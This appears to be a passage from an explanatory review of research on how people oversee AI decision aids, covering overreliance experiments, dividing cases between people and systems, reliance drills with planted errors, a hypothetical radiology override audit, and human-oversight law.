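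Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from the system's recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and lower their performance.

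*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs in a meal-planning task for people with diabetes, with 18 participants per design. Accuracy rose significantly after participants were shown the system's confidence next to their own, but not after they had to answer questions about the system's suggestion.

All 108 participants in that study answered every question before they saw the suggestion, so their decisions also show how well making a first judgement works without further help. They were right on 64.6% of the 2,160 questions at first and on 67.5% after the suggestion, while the system was right on 77.5%. They switched to the system's answer 42% of the time when only the system was right, and gave up their own answer 46% of the time when only they were right. Chen and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but participants would have done much better by accepting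 every suggestion. They could not tell good suggestions from bad ones, and pausing to think doesn't give people the evidence they need to do so.

### Who decides which cases

In the designs described so far, a person decides every case. An organisation can instead divide the cases between people and the system, either by letting people choose which ones to hand over or by fixing in advance which ones the system decides.

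People who choose what to delegate need to know when the system would do better than they would. *Knowing (not) to know* describes two experiments in which experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI system. Some first saw explanations of how the system reached its predictions, which brought their confidence closer to their actual performance and led them to delegate more often and more effectively. The explanations had these effects only when they revealed that the system's logic differed from the experts' own, which lowered the experts' confidence. Experts who were performing well could lose confidence too, so the explanations might lead them to delegate cases they should have kept.

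#### Measuring where people add something

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method for dividing cases without testing every possible design. Two of them had also worked on the X-ray experiment. The method needs a system that gives calibrated probabilities and one measured curve, V(x), which is the share of cases people get right when the system displays probability x. A designer can then compare two figures for each case:

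accuracy if the system decides = the larger of x and 1 − x

accuracy if a person decides after seeing x = V(x)

To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 Americans each judge whether 30 statements taken from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw the probability that GPT-4o, a leading language model when the experiment began in July 2024, assigned to each statement, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of a larger prize. The table shows three points on the curve.

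| System's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the system decides | Accuracy if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the system when it was unsure, giving probabilities between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. They could have matched the system's confident answers by copying them, so they must have given those answers too little weight. Overall, people were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the system's 73.3%, because their advantage on uncertain statements offset their losses on the rest.

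The curve can also predict the effect of showing people less information. If people know only that 65% of all statements are true, it predicts they will be right 67.3% of the time. If they also learn whether a statement belongs to a low, middle or high group, the prediction rises to 73.2%. The researchers tested five designs on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every design.

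| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the system's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| System decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
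| System decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 points. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This wasn't quite true, because statements on which the system was confident were also slightly easier for people. That may explain why people did better than predicted when they didn't have the system's help.

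Dividing the cases between people and the system worked better than having people decide with the system's help or letting the system decide alone. Once the system had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others added 0.2 points, which was not significant. This resembles the finding for X-rays, where few cases were best decided by a radiologist with the system's help. But where a person had to decide every case, showing the system's probability added 3.4 points, and showing it as one of three levels worked as well as giving an exact figure.

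The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the system's answer had been used whenever its two highest probabilities were far apart, and the student's answer otherwise. Students who saw those probabilities were 60.5% accurate. But the calculation reused the students' answers, and nobody tested the rule on a new group.

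#### Why people underused the system

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated why the fact-checkers gave the system too little weight. Correcting their overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how they weighed the system's probability would have added only 0.1. As an example of this overconfidence, 29% of the statements that participants called certainly false were true. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment weighed their own evidence about right but gave the system's far too little weight. Amateurs may therefore need to learn how often they are wrong, while professionals may need to learn how accurate the system is.

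Participants put in less effort when the system was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the system gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. This had little effect on the quality of their evidence, so hiding confident scores to keep people working would have done more harm than good here. It could be worthwhile in a task where effort matters more.

The best division also changes as systems improve. The researchers applied the same curve to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which got 86.4% of statements right with access to the web. The share of statements that people should decide fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the best division would reach 86.7%, only 0.3 points above the model alone. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's probability, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given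 probability from the new model as they did in 2024. In a sample of 20 of the model's errors, the researchers traced 12 to a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

#### Override rights that depend on skill

Since some judges override a risk score well and most do so badly, a court could let only the good ones override it. In the bail study, however, individual results were too imprecise to identify the best judges. The gain may also be small. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tailored the division of cases to participants' early accuracy, effort or understanding of the task, predicted accuracy hardly improved. But their participants were amateurs assessing Wikipedia statements, and judges may differ more in what they know.

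Letting judges earn the right to override also raises objections about fairness. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A judge could earn the right with good average accuracy and still make most of her mistakes about one group. A court would have to measure her accuracy for each group separately, which leaves even fewer cases to judge her by. Defendants could also complain that their chance of an individual decision depends on which judge is on duty, although that is already true wherever judges differ in skill.

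Accountability is a harder problem. Green argues that human oversight lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff for the faults of systems the staff did not choose. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators' sloppy work, not the technology. A judge without override rights would be in a worse position, because she would be signing decisions she could not change. Her role might also become too small to satisfy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

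Under a milder rule, everyone could override the AI's recommendation but would need to give a written reason or get a supervisor's approval, as the Allegheny hotline required for some calls. Green lists both as measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

### Keeping reliance calibrated

A design that works at first may stop working as people grow used to the system or its developers change it. The usual suggestion is to give people feedback, which was associated with better results in the meta-analysis of human-AI experiments but doesn't always work. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and still gave confident predictions too little weight. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, participants saw an AI system's classification of each patient and what happened after they gave or withheld a treatment. According to the paper's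 subtitle, physicians, too, "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions".

#### Planted errors

When AI errors are rare, people get little practice detecting them. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose introducing errors deliberately. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An investigator secretly alters a system's advice, for example by instructing a language model to give a convincing but false diagnosis, and records whether the user notices.

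The investigator first has to choose an error that the user could have avoided by working alone, because accepting any other error wouldn't show overreliance. Someone must be ready to stop the drill before it harms a patient, and a manager might schedule it away from emergencies. For the most dangerous settings, such as control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. After the drill, the investigator explains it to the user and checks for harm. Users who keep missing errors might get a warning first and a course later. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* also recommends training clinicians in simulation with deliberately wrong recommendations.

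Drills are still a proposal without trial results, and Hunter and colleagues see several risks. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, switch to AI tools that nobody monitors, or start rejecting good advice. The scoring creates the last risk, because someone who rejects everything passes every drill. An organisation can reduce it by also counting how often the same people reject correct recommendations.

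Planted errors also make the system less reliable. If it makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and an investigator replaces 50 correct recommendations with false ones, its error rate doubles. Users who respond sensibly to what they see will then trust the system less than its actual reliability warrants. Keeping drills rare, or running them outside normal work, limits this effect but makes them less like the situation they are meant to test.

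#### An audit of 200 disagreements

A hospital can learn more from its own records if radiologists enter a first reading and their confidence in it before they see the system's answer. It could then collect, say, 200 scans on which the radiologist's first reading differed from the system's, and have independent specialists decide which reading was right without knowing which was the system's.

| First reading | Final decision | Scans | Final decision right |
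|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Accepted the system's answer | 80 | 64 |
| Unsure | Overrode it | 40 | 8 |
| Sure | Accepted the system's answer | 40 | 17 |
| Sure | Overrode it | 40 | 23 |

The radiologists made 112 correct decisions. Only 31 of their 80 overrides were right. When they had been sure, 23 of 40 overrides were right, compared with 8 of 40 when they had been unsure. Forbidding all overrides would raise the number of correct decisions to 130, because the system was right on 130 scans, but it would also block the overrides made when radiologists had been sure, more than half of which were right.

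If the radiologists had accepted every recommendation when unsure and none when sure, they would have been right on 96 + 46 = 142 scans. That rule accepts 120 recommendations, the same number they accepted. They were relying on the system the right amount, and all 30 correct decisions they lost came from accepting its recommendations in the wrong cases. A prompt that appears when a radiologist who was unsure is about to override the system would address this problem, but a campaign to increase or reduce trust would not.

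The audit supports this rule more strongly when radiologists are unsure than when they are sure. When they were unsure, the system was right on 96 of 120 scans (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 87%). When they were sure, they were right in 46 of 80 disagreements with the system (57.5%, with an interval of about 47% to 68%), so they might be no better than the system on those scans. If the 57.5% held up, the hospital would need around 170 such disagreements, about twice as many, before the interval excluded 50%.

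The numbers are far too small to rank individual radiologists. If ten radiologists had shared these cases equally, each would have made eight overrides. Someone who got five of the eight right could have a true success rate anywhere between about 25% and 91%.

The specialists should also reread a sample of scans on which the radiologist and the system agreed, because a log of disagreements leaves out errors that both made. If missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy patient, the hospital should count the two errors separately and give missed cancers more weight.

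### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. Hunter and colleagues note that it requires providers to take account of people's tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". This wording covers over-reliance but not under-reliance. A provider could respond by adding obstacles that make people reject more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, which would make decisions worse wherever users already reject too many.

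Many other rules rely on human oversight. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to override the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

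Green argues that these policies assume an ability people lack. Judges and other officials can already override most systems, but their overrides usually make decisions worse. Explanations often fail to help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists after training. Oversight also does harm by making a flawed system seem safe to adopt. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any decision.

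The UK Information Commissioner's Office and a European working party both suggest that if people agree with a system too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. Rubber-stamping is a reasonable concern, but the agreement rate is a bad test for it. If a system is right in 99% of cases and someone overrides it in 5%, at least four out of five of those overrides must be wrong.

The evidence on design partly answers this critique. Green thinks it is nearly impossible to check a system that agencies adopted because it predicts better than people do. But a system that is better on average can still be worse on some cases. In the fact-checking experiment, people did better than the system whenever its confidence was low. The students who read a language model's explanations of logic questions also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Green accepts that better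 design, including cognitive forcing, may improve oversight, but says whether it does is an open empirical question.

A second reply is that people who override a system badly may still decide better than they did before they had it. In the meta-analysis, people with a system usually did better than people alone. This can justify giving officials a system, but it does not justify the policies that rely on those officials to catch the system's errors.

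Green would keep human oversight but make agencies prove that it works. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to publish its reasons, along with evidence that the proposed oversight is effective and that the system improves people's decisions. It would then need public approval. If a system needed frequent overrides to be acceptable, the agency would have to improve it or do without it. A hospital could gather such evidence by having its staff read old scans with and without the system. This would be harder for a court, because its old cases show only what happened to the people it released.
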